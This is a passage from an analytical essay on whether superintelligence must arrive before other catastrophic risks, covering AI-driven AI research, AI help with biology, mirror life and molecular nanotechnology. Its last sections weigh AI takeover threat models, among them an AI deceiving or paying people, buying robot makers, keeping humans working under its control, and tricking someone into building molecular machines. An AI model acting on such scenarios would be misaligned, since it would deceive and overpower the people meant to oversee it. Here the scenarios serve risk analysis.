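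But one company might produce most of these small contributions itself if it can run tens of thousands of capable AI researchers. The speedrun fits Hanson's view because its gains were small and numerous, but it isn't evidence about whether one company could collect enough such gains to get far ahead of the others.

Today's AI researchers also find some kinds of improvement easier than others. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with an apple harvest. The robot picks the low-hanging fruit, and the agent likewise makes the easier improvements and leaves the harder ones. If this comparison is right, progress may surge when companies first use AI for research and then slow down, unless the early improvements also enable the agent to make harder ones.

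### Services instead of a single mind

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler (2018) argued that people should stop imagining one machine that tries to become more intelligent. AI systems come out of research and development, which consists of many fairly narrow tasks. As companies automate those tasks, AI technology as a whole improves faster and faster, without any individual system having to rewrite itself. Drexler expected this to lead to "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that can perform nearly any task, including developing new services.

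Part of Drexler's argument is that the word "intelligence" covers both learning and competence. We call a child intelligent if she learns quickly, even though she can't yet do much, but we also use the word for an expert who solves hard problems and has stopped learning. So a machine that can learn anything may not be good at everything yet. Someone has to train it in organic chemistry and in ancient Greek, and Drexler doubted that it made sense to treat all such training as one task.

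He also thought a system could be superintelligent without pursuing goals in the world. His example was a translation program with extensive knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology. It takes in one text and produces another, and he thought this did not make it an agent.

Current language models are more unified than the systems Drexler pictured, but his account of how AI improves itself still largely holds. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise describes how AI agents, people, automated tests and computing facilities can together achieve recursive improvement without any one AI rewriting its own code.

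If Drexler is right, superintelligence may have no clear date of arrival. A collection of services could outperform people at everything and still be too loosely connected to count as a superintelligence under Bostrom's definition. Progress would also be slower than in a sudden intelligence explosion, which would leave more time for other dangers to arrive first.

### AI doing AI research in 2026

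By 2026 companies were using AI for much of their own research, so there was finally some evidence about the feedback loop. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from January, notes that some observers took this use of AI as a sign that full automation of AI research was coming.

On 17 September Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published figures on how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude at least does large parts under close human direction, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

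These are Anthropic's ratings of its own product. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that to make them, the company compiled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied how people carried out each kind of task and how much AI they used, and a separate Claude model chose the level of automation. Using a separate model is a sensible precaution, but the two may well make the same mistakes.

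Even if the ratings are accurate, the share of work that AI leads doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. But The Decoder reports that human review of the code had become the new bottleneck there, and writing code faster is much less useful if the code then waits for review.

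People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an earlier Anthropic risk report, cites evidence that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to surveys on this question. It also criticizes Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. The lack of fully autonomous work is therefore only modestly reassuring.

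### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to work out how strong the feedback loop would have to be. They asked when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. In their simplest usable version, this happens when

(return to research) × (effect of better AI on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on AI) > 1

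Each factor is an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Suppose better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and the extra effort produces better algorithms. If the resulting improvement in algorithms is larger than the one that started the loop, progress accelerates by itself. This is a more exact version of Yudkowsky's question about *k*.

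Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency had both been roughly tripling every year. They measured AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On that scale, the effect of better algorithms is about 6.5. The remaining factor must therefore be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15%.

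To see whether it did, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When the older model came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point, so the loop was a little over half as strong as it needed to be. Productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold over the same 16 points to reach the threshold.

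Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true average may be further below the threshold. But the recent gain per point could be higher than the average over all 16 points. If the last eight points had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent gain would be about 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a note METR (2026) published in July, two of them called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

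*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), a Forethought paper, gives a further reason for caution. Whether growth eventually explodes depends on the whole future course of the feedback loop, so nobody can confirm or exclude an explosion by measuring the loop's strength over a short period. A measurement above the threshold is still evidence for an explosion, and one below it is evidence against, but the loop could weaken or strengthen later.

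AI could also speed up only part of the loop. Suppose training an AI involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing power for that process to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this burst of progress a "growth spurt". It would end unless AI also learned to improve the other process.

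*Must Superintelligence Come Before Other Existential Risks?* considers it more likely that AI will accelerate first in tasks where a computer can easily check the answer, such as programming and parts of mathematics. The same system might improve slowly at tasks where success is hard to measure. It could then become superhuman at making algorithms more efficient without being a superintelligence, which would have to exceed people in virtually all domains. But a narrow system might discover a much better way for machines to learn, and progress could then spread quickly to everything else.

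### Simple, fast and cheap

Progress can speed up even while each step gets harder. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), a paper from October, distinguishes the pace of progress in calendar time from the work each improvement takes. Suppose each new AI model takes twice as much research as the last, but the company has four times as many AI agents to do it. Each model then arrives in half the time. Someone looking only at release dates might think AI was becoming easier to improve.

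Training and testing a new system takes time, which limits how fast the loop can run. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time for one cycle the generation time. If every generation doubles an AI's ability and takes six months, ten generations produce a thousandfold gain in five years. If each generation instead takes half as long as the one before, all ten fit into less than a year. But if no generation can take less than a month, the ten take about seventeen and a half months. A mathematical explosion, in which ability grows towards infinity by a fixed date, is possible only if the generation time shrinks towards zero, which the paper describes as highly unlikely. But even a tenfold speed-up would bring a decade's worth of AI progress every year.

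Fast progress can also be very expensive. OpenAI's median researcher went from spending almost nothing on AI coding agents in February to about $600 a day in late August, according to an OpenAI chart reproduced by Simon Willison (2026). That would come to roughly $150,000 over 250 working days. Experiments cost much more. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and 10% to the final training of its models. More AI researchers will have more ideas to test, so they may raise this cost.

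Superintelligence could come before other dangers even if it took a thousand separate advances and a trillion dollars, because the order depends only on when each arrives.

Cost has more to do with whether people can prevent superintelligence. If a few programmers could build it on ordinary computers, governments would struggle to stop every group that tried. They can find and close an enormous data centre much more easily. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led developers in the United States to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. So if superintelligence is quick but expensive to build, it may well arrive before other dangers, but people have a better chance of delaying it if they choose to.

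## Biological catastrophe without superintelligence

A terrible pandemic could come before superintelligence, because pandemics can begin without AI or human intent. Influenza killed tens of millions of people around the end of the First World War, and nobody can be sure how likely a much worse natural outbreak is. In *Questioning Estimates of Natural Pandemic Risk*, Manheim (2018) argues that the historical record leaves far more uncertainty about this risk than some analysts had thought. Those analysts had concluded that artificial disease events were more likely to cause a global catastrophe and deserved more attention, because history records almost no natural ones that large.

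Most of the debate is about pandemics that people cause, by accident or on purpose. People disagree about whether anyone could cause a biological catastrophe with today's AI or without any AI, and about whether such a catastrophe could be existential. Experiments now provide some evidence on the first question, but hardly any on the second.

### A trial with 153 novices

For years the evidence about AI and dangerous biology came mostly from written tests. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of that evidence, found the studies immature, often speculative and sometimes opaque about their methods. It concluded that the language models and biological software of the time posed no immediate risk. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that the models available a few months later did pose one. They called for better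 tests of whether a model can guide someone through a whole task, but warned that these might not be enough to avoid a catastrophe.

Models were already outscoring experts on written questions about laboratory work, but someone with a correct written answer may still make mistakes at the bench, such as contaminating a sample. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial, run in a laboratory in the summer of 2025, of how much AI helps with the physical work. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

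Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They knew the goals but received no instructions, and the staff who judged their results did not know who had used AI. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks.

A difference of one person is no evidence that AI made things worse. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing human cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. That difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the tasks they failed to finish.

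In an analysis they had not planned before the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but it also makes a benefit greater than 2.6-fold look unlikely, at least for these people using these models.

One reason is that the models made mistakes novices could not recognize. They gave good step-by-step help with some procedures but often got the details wrong when a task required exact analysis. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, the people who had AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

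The trial was too small to be conclusive. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core sequence. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. It also didn't measure how much AI helps experts, who can spot wrong answers and ask better questions. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with experienced biologists. The models tested are also more than a year old, and newer ones may make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back.

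Participants in the trial had some advantages over a real attacker. They had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain any materials, and never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. But they were also at a disadvantage because they could not ask another person for help or study at home, and they had to stop after eight weeks.

In the internet group, five people with almost no training completed all three core tasks in two months without any AI, which matters for the dispute about superintelligence too. They were still very far from making a weapon, let alone causing a pandemic. But ordinary people can learn some of the practical skills, so the main obstacles must be other things, such as the need for specialist knowledge, the difficulty of putting the whole project together, or the fact that hardly anyone wants to do it.

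### What the forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. Respondents estimated the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about solving laboratory problems.

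Most of the experts did not expect AI to do that until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. Taken literally, their answers implied that the risk had risen fivefold before the institute published them.

A later survey suggests that the test result worried forecasters less than expected. After o3 had matched the virologists, the institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the Hong trial and the risk of a large outbreak. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the respondents' median estimate of the risk for 2028 was still 0.3%. The comparison is rough, because the later survey also counted outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion, whatever the death toll. People may overestimate how much a new capability will worry them once it exists, or the later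 group may have trusted written tests less.

Before the trial's results came out, the median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish the core sequence. The virologists, who knew most about the work, were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. The superforecasters' medians of 8% and 16% were closer but still too high.

When the institute told them the true results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. This is a sensible response to one small trial, because novices are only one possible source of an outbreak. The question also covered laboratory accidents, which can happen without AI or bad intentions. Parry and colleagues then described an imaginary repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet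 group. The median risk estimate rose to 0.7%.

The earlier formula turns these annual figures into the chance that people would cause an outbreak of this size before superintelligence arrives. If superintelligence were thirty years away, that chance would be about 9% at a constant annual risk of 0.3%, and about 36% at 1.5%. Even at the higher figure, superintelligence would be somewhat more likely to come first, but the order would be far from certain.

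Governments and companies can also reduce the risk. In the first survey, the median expert put it at 1.25% a year if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus. That estimate fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also made it harder for people to get around their models' refusals and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to check their customers and orders.

All these forecasts concern an outbreak that kills about one person in 80,000. Such an outbreak would be a disaster, but Covid-19 killed many times more people without ending civilization. The forecasts therefore support the view that a biological catastrophe could come before superintelligence, but they don't settle whether an existential one could.

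### Known weapons and novel ones

The best public information about newer models comes from the companies that make them. Anthropic defines two levels of help that a model could give with chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts whose skill, in Anthropic's view, limits the development of new weapons.

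In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5 had passed the first threshold, CB-1, but not the second, CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and said that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In July it placed Claude Opus 5 at the same level. In September it reached the same judgment about Claude Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". It released the public version of that model, Claude Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

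The trial, in which AI barely helped anyone finish, does not necessarily contradict this, because it used models from a year earlier and its participants had less training than the person Anthropic has in mind. Hong and colleagues also counted finished work in a laboratory, whereas a developer has to judge what a model could contribute to an attack that nobody can ethically test. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, Anthropic also says that its newest models can provide guidance beyond what people usually find online. If so, internet access is a weaker substitute for AI than it was in 2025.

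The distinction between known and new weapons matters because it roughly matches the distinction between catastrophic and existential risk. Humanity has survived every disease it has encountered so far, and for many of them it has vaccines, treatments or at least a plan. A weapon based on a known disease could kill enormous numbers of people, but it would be surprising if it ended civilization. People who think biology could end civilization are usually worried about something new. A model that has reached CB-1 is therefore evidence that AI short of superintelligence could contribute to a global catastrophe, but much weaker evidence that it could contribute to an existential one.

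The match is rough, because a new weapon could be less harmful than an old one, and a known disease could do unusual damage after a war.

Anthropic's definition of CB-2 also counts against strict necessity. If a shortage of experts limits new weapons, then some people can already do the work, or could with enough time and money. An AI that replaced these experts would make their skill much more common, which would raise the number of capable people in Sotos's model, but it would not supply an ability that humans lack. Narrow AI might be enough to replace them.

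It is unclear how much to rely on Anthropic's verdict. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes that the verdict depends heavily on evaluations that require a lot of human work. As far as the reviewers know, the newest automated test for CB-2 dates from May 2026, before Mythos 5 came out. Tests that need many skilled people are expensive to repeat for every new model, and companies now release models every few weeks.

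The threshold has also changed. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' documents, records that CB-2 used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. CB-2 now requires that a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording may well be harder to meet, because a model could give a team of decent scientists a lot of help without replacing the best in the world. A model that hasn't passed CB-2 could therefore still increase risk considerably.

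### Mirror life

Mirror life is the clearest example of a new biological danger that people identified without superintelligence. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images of each other, and all known life uses the same form for each main type. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one. In December 2024 a group of scientists, some of whom had hoped to make one, warned that mirror bacteria could do unprecedented harm to people, animals and plants. They thought that creating them was probably at least a decade away and would require large investments and several technical advances.

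One reply, *Moderately skeptical of risks of mirror biology*, stresses that the warning concerns only a particular kind of mirror bacteria, and that the scientists did not consider mirror viruses much of a threat. It also recalls a 2019 argument about AI, in which people who were alarmed said dangerous general AI might exist within a decade and others said it was a decade or more away. These positions are compatible, and the two sides actually disagreed about what to do in the meantime. Much the same could be true of mirror life, since someone can accept that it is at least ten years away and still think researchers should stop now.

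Mirror life does not fit neatly into any simple view of whether superintelligence must come first. The scientists who raised the alarm expected human researchers to be able to create it eventually, so superintelligence is not strictly necessary. But the estimate of "at least a decade" has no upper limit, and if unaided laboratories would need forty years, superintelligence might easily come first. AI could also speed up the research enough for mirror life to come first, as with the hypothetical pathogen earlier.

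Any predicted date for mirror life assumes that scientists keep working on it. Nielsen pointed out that many of those involved have stopped. If the others stop too, mirror life may never be created, by choice rather than because of a technical obstacle. It would be much harder to persuade AI companies to stop their work, because they have so much revenue at stake.

### Would anyone survive?

People who expect dreadful pandemics disagree about whether one could be existential. *People in bunkers, "sardines" and why biorisks may be overrated* accepts that biology could cause major global catastrophes and that humanity's long-term future matters enormously. It doubts that a disease would cause extinction, because the disease would have to reach nearly everyone, including people who live in isolated places or have taken shelter.

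The share of humanity that a disease kills is the share that catches it multiplied by the share of those infected who die. If both were 95%, which would be far worse than any pandemic in history, about 90% of people would die and nearly 800 million would survive. To leave only 800,000 survivors, both shares would have to be at least 99.99%. In practice, people would also isolate themselves and close borders long before a disease spread that far.

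*What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a catastrophe that kills 99.99% of humanity, leaving about 800,000 people, and concludes that extinction as a direct result is fairly unlikely. In *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad writes that the survivors of a war that killed 99% of people could, and probably would, rebuild civilization. The argument is, if anything, stronger for a pandemic, which would leave houses, libraries and machines intact.

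Thorstad has become one of the best-known critics of high estimates of existential risk. In *David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, he said he does not think existential risk is very high. He still supports pandemic prevention, and credits effective altruists with warning about pandemics before Covid-19. But he objects to the claim that this work is valuable mainly because it protects all future generations. If a pandemic would kill ten million people but leave civilization intact, preventing malaria might do more good for the same money.

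One reply is that a catastrophe can be existential without killing everyone. Eight hundred thousand people scattered over several continents could avoid extinction and still fail to rebuild, or they might build something much worse, such as a cruel and stable dictatorship. This is a fair point about the definition, but its defenders then need reasons to think that the damage would be permanent. Shulman, for one, expected survivors to recover lost technology.

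*Out-of-distribution Bioattacks*, a blog post, argues that the world is heading for a time when one biological attack by an individual or small group could kill everyone, even though the deadliest such attack so far, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. The post reasons that causing a global pandemic takes less and less knowledge, talent, money and determination. People who would never have managed it, or never have bothered, will then be able to try, and an AI model without safeguards could speed this up.

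This is a good reason not to assume that future death tolls will be small because past ones were. It explains why there could be more attempts and why more of them could succeed. But it doesn't by itself explain how any of them would reach the last survivors, which is the step that sceptics doubt. To do that, the pathogen would have to be unlike anything in nature. The possibilities include novel weapons and dangers such as mirror life, from which a remote island might offer little protection.

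80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* reports researchers' estimates of the risk of extinction over the next hundred years, which range from just over 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Even the highest estimate, spread evenly over the century, gives only about a 0.3% chance in the next thirty years. The chance of an outbreak that kills 100,000 people is 9% over the same period, about thirty times as high. The risk of extinction could well grow as the tools improve. Still, on these estimates, even if superintelligence were several decades away, it would probably arrive before a pandemic that killed everyone.

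Thorstad thinks people should give such estimates very little weight. He argues that a forecast mixes real information with random error and the shared biases of the forecaster's community. When a question is very hard and the community is close-knit, hardly any of the answer is information. The Hong trial gives him some support. If virologists could overestimate the results of an eight-week experiment in their own field by a factor of four or more, nobody should rely heavily on their guesses about the end of humanity.

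But unreliable estimates are not evidence of safety. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of the academic literature, lists engineered biology among the plausible causes of extinction and says that extinction may seem unlikely but "cannot be ruled out". Thorstad admits that when he discusses these risks with effective altruists, they usually agree within an hour that there is little evidence, and find that they disagree about what to assume without it. He assumes that claims about the end of humanity are extraordinary and need strong support, while his opponents think that a danger that breaks no known scientific law deserves at least a small probability. Estimates of whether a pandemic will end civilization before superintelligence arrives currently depend more on this starting assumption than on anything biologists have measured.

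## Nanotechnology and superintelligence: which needs which?

The claim that superintelligence must come first looks strongest for molecular nanotechnology, because nobody has come close to building it. But some critics thought the reverse, that an AI could not seriously threaten humanity until it had nanotechnology.

### What Drexler proposed

Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients and letting them collide at random. Eric Drexler proposed a more controlled method, now called mechanosynthesis. A tiny machine would hold a reactive fragment of a molecule, press it against a chosen spot and leave it bonded there. Such machines could repeat this step many times to build large objects with nearly every atom in its intended place.

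Living cells already do something similar when they join amino acids into proteins. This shows that nanoscale machines can assemble exact structures, but it doesn't show that stiff, fast machines could assemble almost anything.

The Nanofactory Collaboration, a project led by the theorists Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, describes a "nanofactory" that might fit on a desk. It would use electricity and cooling to turn simple hydrocarbons such as propane into large, atomically precise products, which could include more nanofactories. If each nanofactory could make its own weight in new ones every three days, one kilogram of them would grow to more than a million tonnes in 90 days, given enough materials, power and cooling.

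People feared grey goo because of this kind of growth, but a nanofactory could be dangerous without making anything that copies itself in the wild. If nanofactories were cheap and common, many people could make weapons that only states can make today. If only states had them, those states might build weapons worse than any that now exist. Nanotechnology could also reduce the danger, if states replaced their nuclear arsenals with weapons that were more useful to them and less likely to end civilization.

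### What people have managed so far

Early forecasts of nanotechnology were far too optimistic. In the mid-1990s Drexler's rough date was 2015, and in 1999 Yudkowsky, who feared that nanotechnology would arrive before AI, guessed 2010 at the latest. The Nanofactory Collaboration hoped to assemble complex structures in bulk by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

The collaboration produced mostly theory. One of its studies simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. Releasing the carbon as the tool pulls away is the hard part, because the tool has to bond to the carbon to carry it. In the simulation, a tool with germanium atoms at its tip failed four times out of five, and one with silicon atoms failed every time. The tools also tended to fuse if they touched each other. But a later, more detailed simulation suggested that the germanium tool would work reliably.

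The collaboration had only one experimental team, under the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. After ten months on diamond, the team had a few blurred images of the surface. Without clear images, it couldn't tell whether its atoms had landed there, so it switched to silicon. A computational physicist who reviewed this history in 2023 guessed that, at the existing rate of research, nanofactories were at least sixty years away, if possible at all.

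Researchers have since placed the carbon, though on silicon instead of diamond. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. Freitas and Merkle are among the co-authors.

An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp metal tip over a surface. The Ottawa team reversed the arrangement. Tall molecules standing on a surface act as both the probes and the tools, and the team builds on a flat silicon chip held above them, at 4 degrees above absolute zero. To place a pair of carbon atoms, the researchers:

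1. knock two hydrogen atoms off the chip with a pulse of voltage, which leaves two reactive spots;
2. remove the iodine atom that protects the end of a tool molecule, exposing the carbon pair;
3. line up the tool with the two spots and set the voltage to zero, so that only mechanical force drives the reaction;
4. bring the chip and the tool together and apart repeatedly, going 50 trillionths of a metre deeper each time and taking a new image after each attempt, until the carbon stays on the chip.

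This worked in 184 of 197 attempts. The team also arranged nine pairs in an X, and added a second pair to one already in place to make a chain of four carbon atoms. Their most complicated build was two such chains side by side. Each of the four transfers it requires has a success rate between 84% and 97%, so all four should succeed about 70% of the time.

That is impressive chemistry but still very far from a factory. At 93% per transfer, a run of a hundred transfers would finish without a failure about once in 1,400 tries, and a useful machine might need billions of transfers, so the machines would have to find and correct their own mistakes. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* describes a first step in that direction. With another tool, the company removed single silicon atoms in all 163 tests, and in one case it found and removed an atom misplaced by an earlier operation.

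Biostasis also argues that the experiments largely answer the chemist Richard Smalley, who told Drexler that molecular "fingers" would be too fat to control a reaction and too sticky to let go. It writes for supporters of cryonics, who hope nanotechnology will one day repair frozen bodies, so it has a reason to be hopeful. But a tool has now released its carbon where the researchers wanted it nearly every time. Biostasis admits that the researchers still carry out the reactions one at a time, that each reaction alters the tool, and that independent replication remains an open question.

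*Mechanosynthetic, atom-by-atom fabrication based on inverted-mode scanning tunneling microscopy and molecular tools*, a conference abstract by Blue, Ahmed and colleagues, including several of the same authors, reports adding single silicon atoms as well as removing them. *Electron beams rearrange atoms in a 3D crystal* (Physics World, 2026) describes a different technique, which an international team used to move columns of atoms inside a solid. Neither result is close to a machine that could copy itself.

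### Does nanotechnology need superintelligence?

Cowie and colleagues used quantum-chemical simulations but mention no help from AI. People are therefore making progress towards nanotechnology without superintelligence, though slowly.

In the early 2020s, a researcher who had spent the equivalent of about nine months of full-time work on nanotechnology strategy guessed that there was a 1–2% chance of advanced nanotechnology arriving by 2040 without transformative AI arriving first. He called his numbers "very made up". He defined transformative AI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, which might still fall short of superintelligence.

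He gave such a low figure mainly because he estimated that researchers had come about 10% of the way in 35 years. At a constant pace, the rest would take more than three centuries. The first steps also have few commercial uses, so companies have little reason to pay for them. But he thought Drexler had sketched a plausible route, and nobody knew how fast a large programme could go, since the world was spending only about $10–100 million a year on well-directed work. He gave a 20–70% chance that the technology is possible at all, and if it is, his median date for it was 2110.

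He estimated a chance of about 3% that transformative AI would arrive first and nanotechnology would follow by 2040, multiplying a 16% chance of transformative AI by 2040, a 50% chance that nanotechnology is possible, and a 40% chance that the AI would lead to it in time. About two-thirds of his total probability for nanotechnology by 2040 came from this scenario. Raising the chance of transformative AI by 2040 to 60% and keeping the other two figures would give 12%.

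These estimates support the view that nanotechnology needs superintelligence in practice, but not that it strictly needs it, because slow progress is no evidence that any step is beyond human researchers. In 2026 the Ottawa team did something the collaboration had failed to do for years, which suggests that at least some of the obstacles were hard engineering problems, not absolute barriers. If nanotechnology is physically impossible, superintelligence can't make it possible.

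AI short of superintelligence could still change the order. Suppose that nanotechnology is sixty years away at the human pace, superintelligence is thirty years away, and AI starts to help with nanotechnology research in year 20. By the earlier formula, nanotechnology would come first only if AI made that research more than four times as fast. A speedup that large might be possible for simulation and design, but is less likely for experiments that need a vacuum, extreme cold and many hours of imaging. Superintelligence would therefore probably come first, which fits Forethought's view that nanotechnology will arrive late.

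The strategy researcher also expected plenty of warning. He thought nanotechnology would probably go through a long period in which it looked much like AI does today, with well-known companies and a lot of academic work. People might notice even a secret government programme when leading scientists suddenly stopped publishing. But he could imagine a surprise if AI sped up the research, or if building with scanning microscopes turned out to be much easier than it looked. The Ottawa experiments use that method, which he had not considered the most promising, so they are a small reason to take the second possibility more seriously.

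### Could an AI be dangerous without nanotechnology?

In the LessWrong disputes of 2010 to 2012, Alexander Kruel argued that even a superhuman AI could not do what the Singularity Institute feared without advanced nanotechnology, and that such nanotechnology would already be an existential risk. He therefore thought the institute's scenario was more complicated and less likely than it needed to be, since people could destroy themselves with nanotechnology without AI. He suspected a "conjunction fallacy", the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone.

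An AI catastrophe involving nanotechnology can be more likely than a nanotechnology catastrophe that people cause without AI, because AI may make the nanotechnology possible. It can't be more likely than a nanotechnology catastrophe of any kind, since it is one of those kinds. The strategy researcher estimated about a 3% chance that nanotechnology would arrive by 2040 after transformative AI, and a 1–2% chance that it would arrive by then without it.

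Kruel's argument also doesn't imply that nanotechnology would come before superintelligence. If an AI needs nanotechnology to be dangerous, nanotechnology must come before an AI catastrophe, but the AI could arrive earlier, remain fairly harmless for years, and become dangerous only after helping to develop it.

The institute's defenders also argued that a superhuman AI could simply invent nanotechnology. Kruel doubted that invention would be enough. The AI might send its solutions to a researcher, buy shares in the company that used them and somehow gain control of the product, but he thought this relied on a series of shaky assumptions. A defender replied that an AI's helplessness would be wonderful news, because people would have more time to work out how to make it friendly.

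A stronger reply to Kruel is that an AI could do great harm with what already exists. It could persuade, pay or deceive people, and use the machines and networks they have built. Several readers made this point in the comments on *Contra EY*, a LessWrong post from June 2022 that criticizes Yudkowsky ("EY"). One noted that human leaders have often convinced people to fight for a supposedly higher purpose, and saw no reason why an AI couldn't do the same. Another suggested that an AI could get robots by buying a company that makes them.

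*Contra EY* answers part of this question well. An AI needs electricity, chips and spare parts, which come from a supply chain that employs enormous numbers of people. Even a pencil requires wood, graphite, rubber and metal, along with the trains and ships that carry them. Highly automated factories still need people to bring in materials and refit the machines. A batch of computer chips takes roughly 14 to 24 weeks to make, even in an existing plant. An AI that killed everyone before it could replace their labor would soon stop running, and *Contra EY* predicts that replacing it would take at least thirty years.

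This is a strong argument that an AI that wants to survive wouldn't suddenly exterminate humanity. It's a much weaker argument that such an AI wouldn't take control and keep people working. The AI wouldn't need to replace anyone then, and its rule would be an existential catastrophe if it permanently deprived humanity of most of its potential. The argument also doesn't apply to an AI that doesn't care whether it survives. The post replies that such an AI would have to use methods people could already use, or wait decades for new ones. But as one reader objected, few people could carry out those methods and hardly any of them want to, so an AI that did want to would add to the danger.

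An AI could be an existential danger without nanotechnology. Nanotechnology would matter mainly because it could end the AI's dependence on human workers, and so remove one of its reasons to keep people alive.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

The same post, *Contra EY*, disputes how quickly a superintelligence could develop nanotechnology. Yudkowsky had described a scenario in which an AI designs its first molecular machines on a computer, gets an unsuspecting person to make them, and uses them to build far deadlier ones. *Contra EY* objects that he left out the trial and error. New technologies usually take decades, even when the basic idea is sound. By its count, 27 years passed between the Wright brothers' first efforts and mass-produced aircraft, 36 years between the first synthetic mRNA and a mass-produced mRNA vaccine, and 40 years between Einstein's theory of relativity and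 the atomic bomb.

These figures probably exaggerate how much time experiments need. For much of each period, hardly anyone was working on the problem, or other necessary technologies didn't exist yet. Physicists discovered nuclear fission less than seven years before the first bomb. One reader pointed out that factories and workshops had built huge numbers of aircraft for the First World War within about fifteen years of the Wrights starting work.

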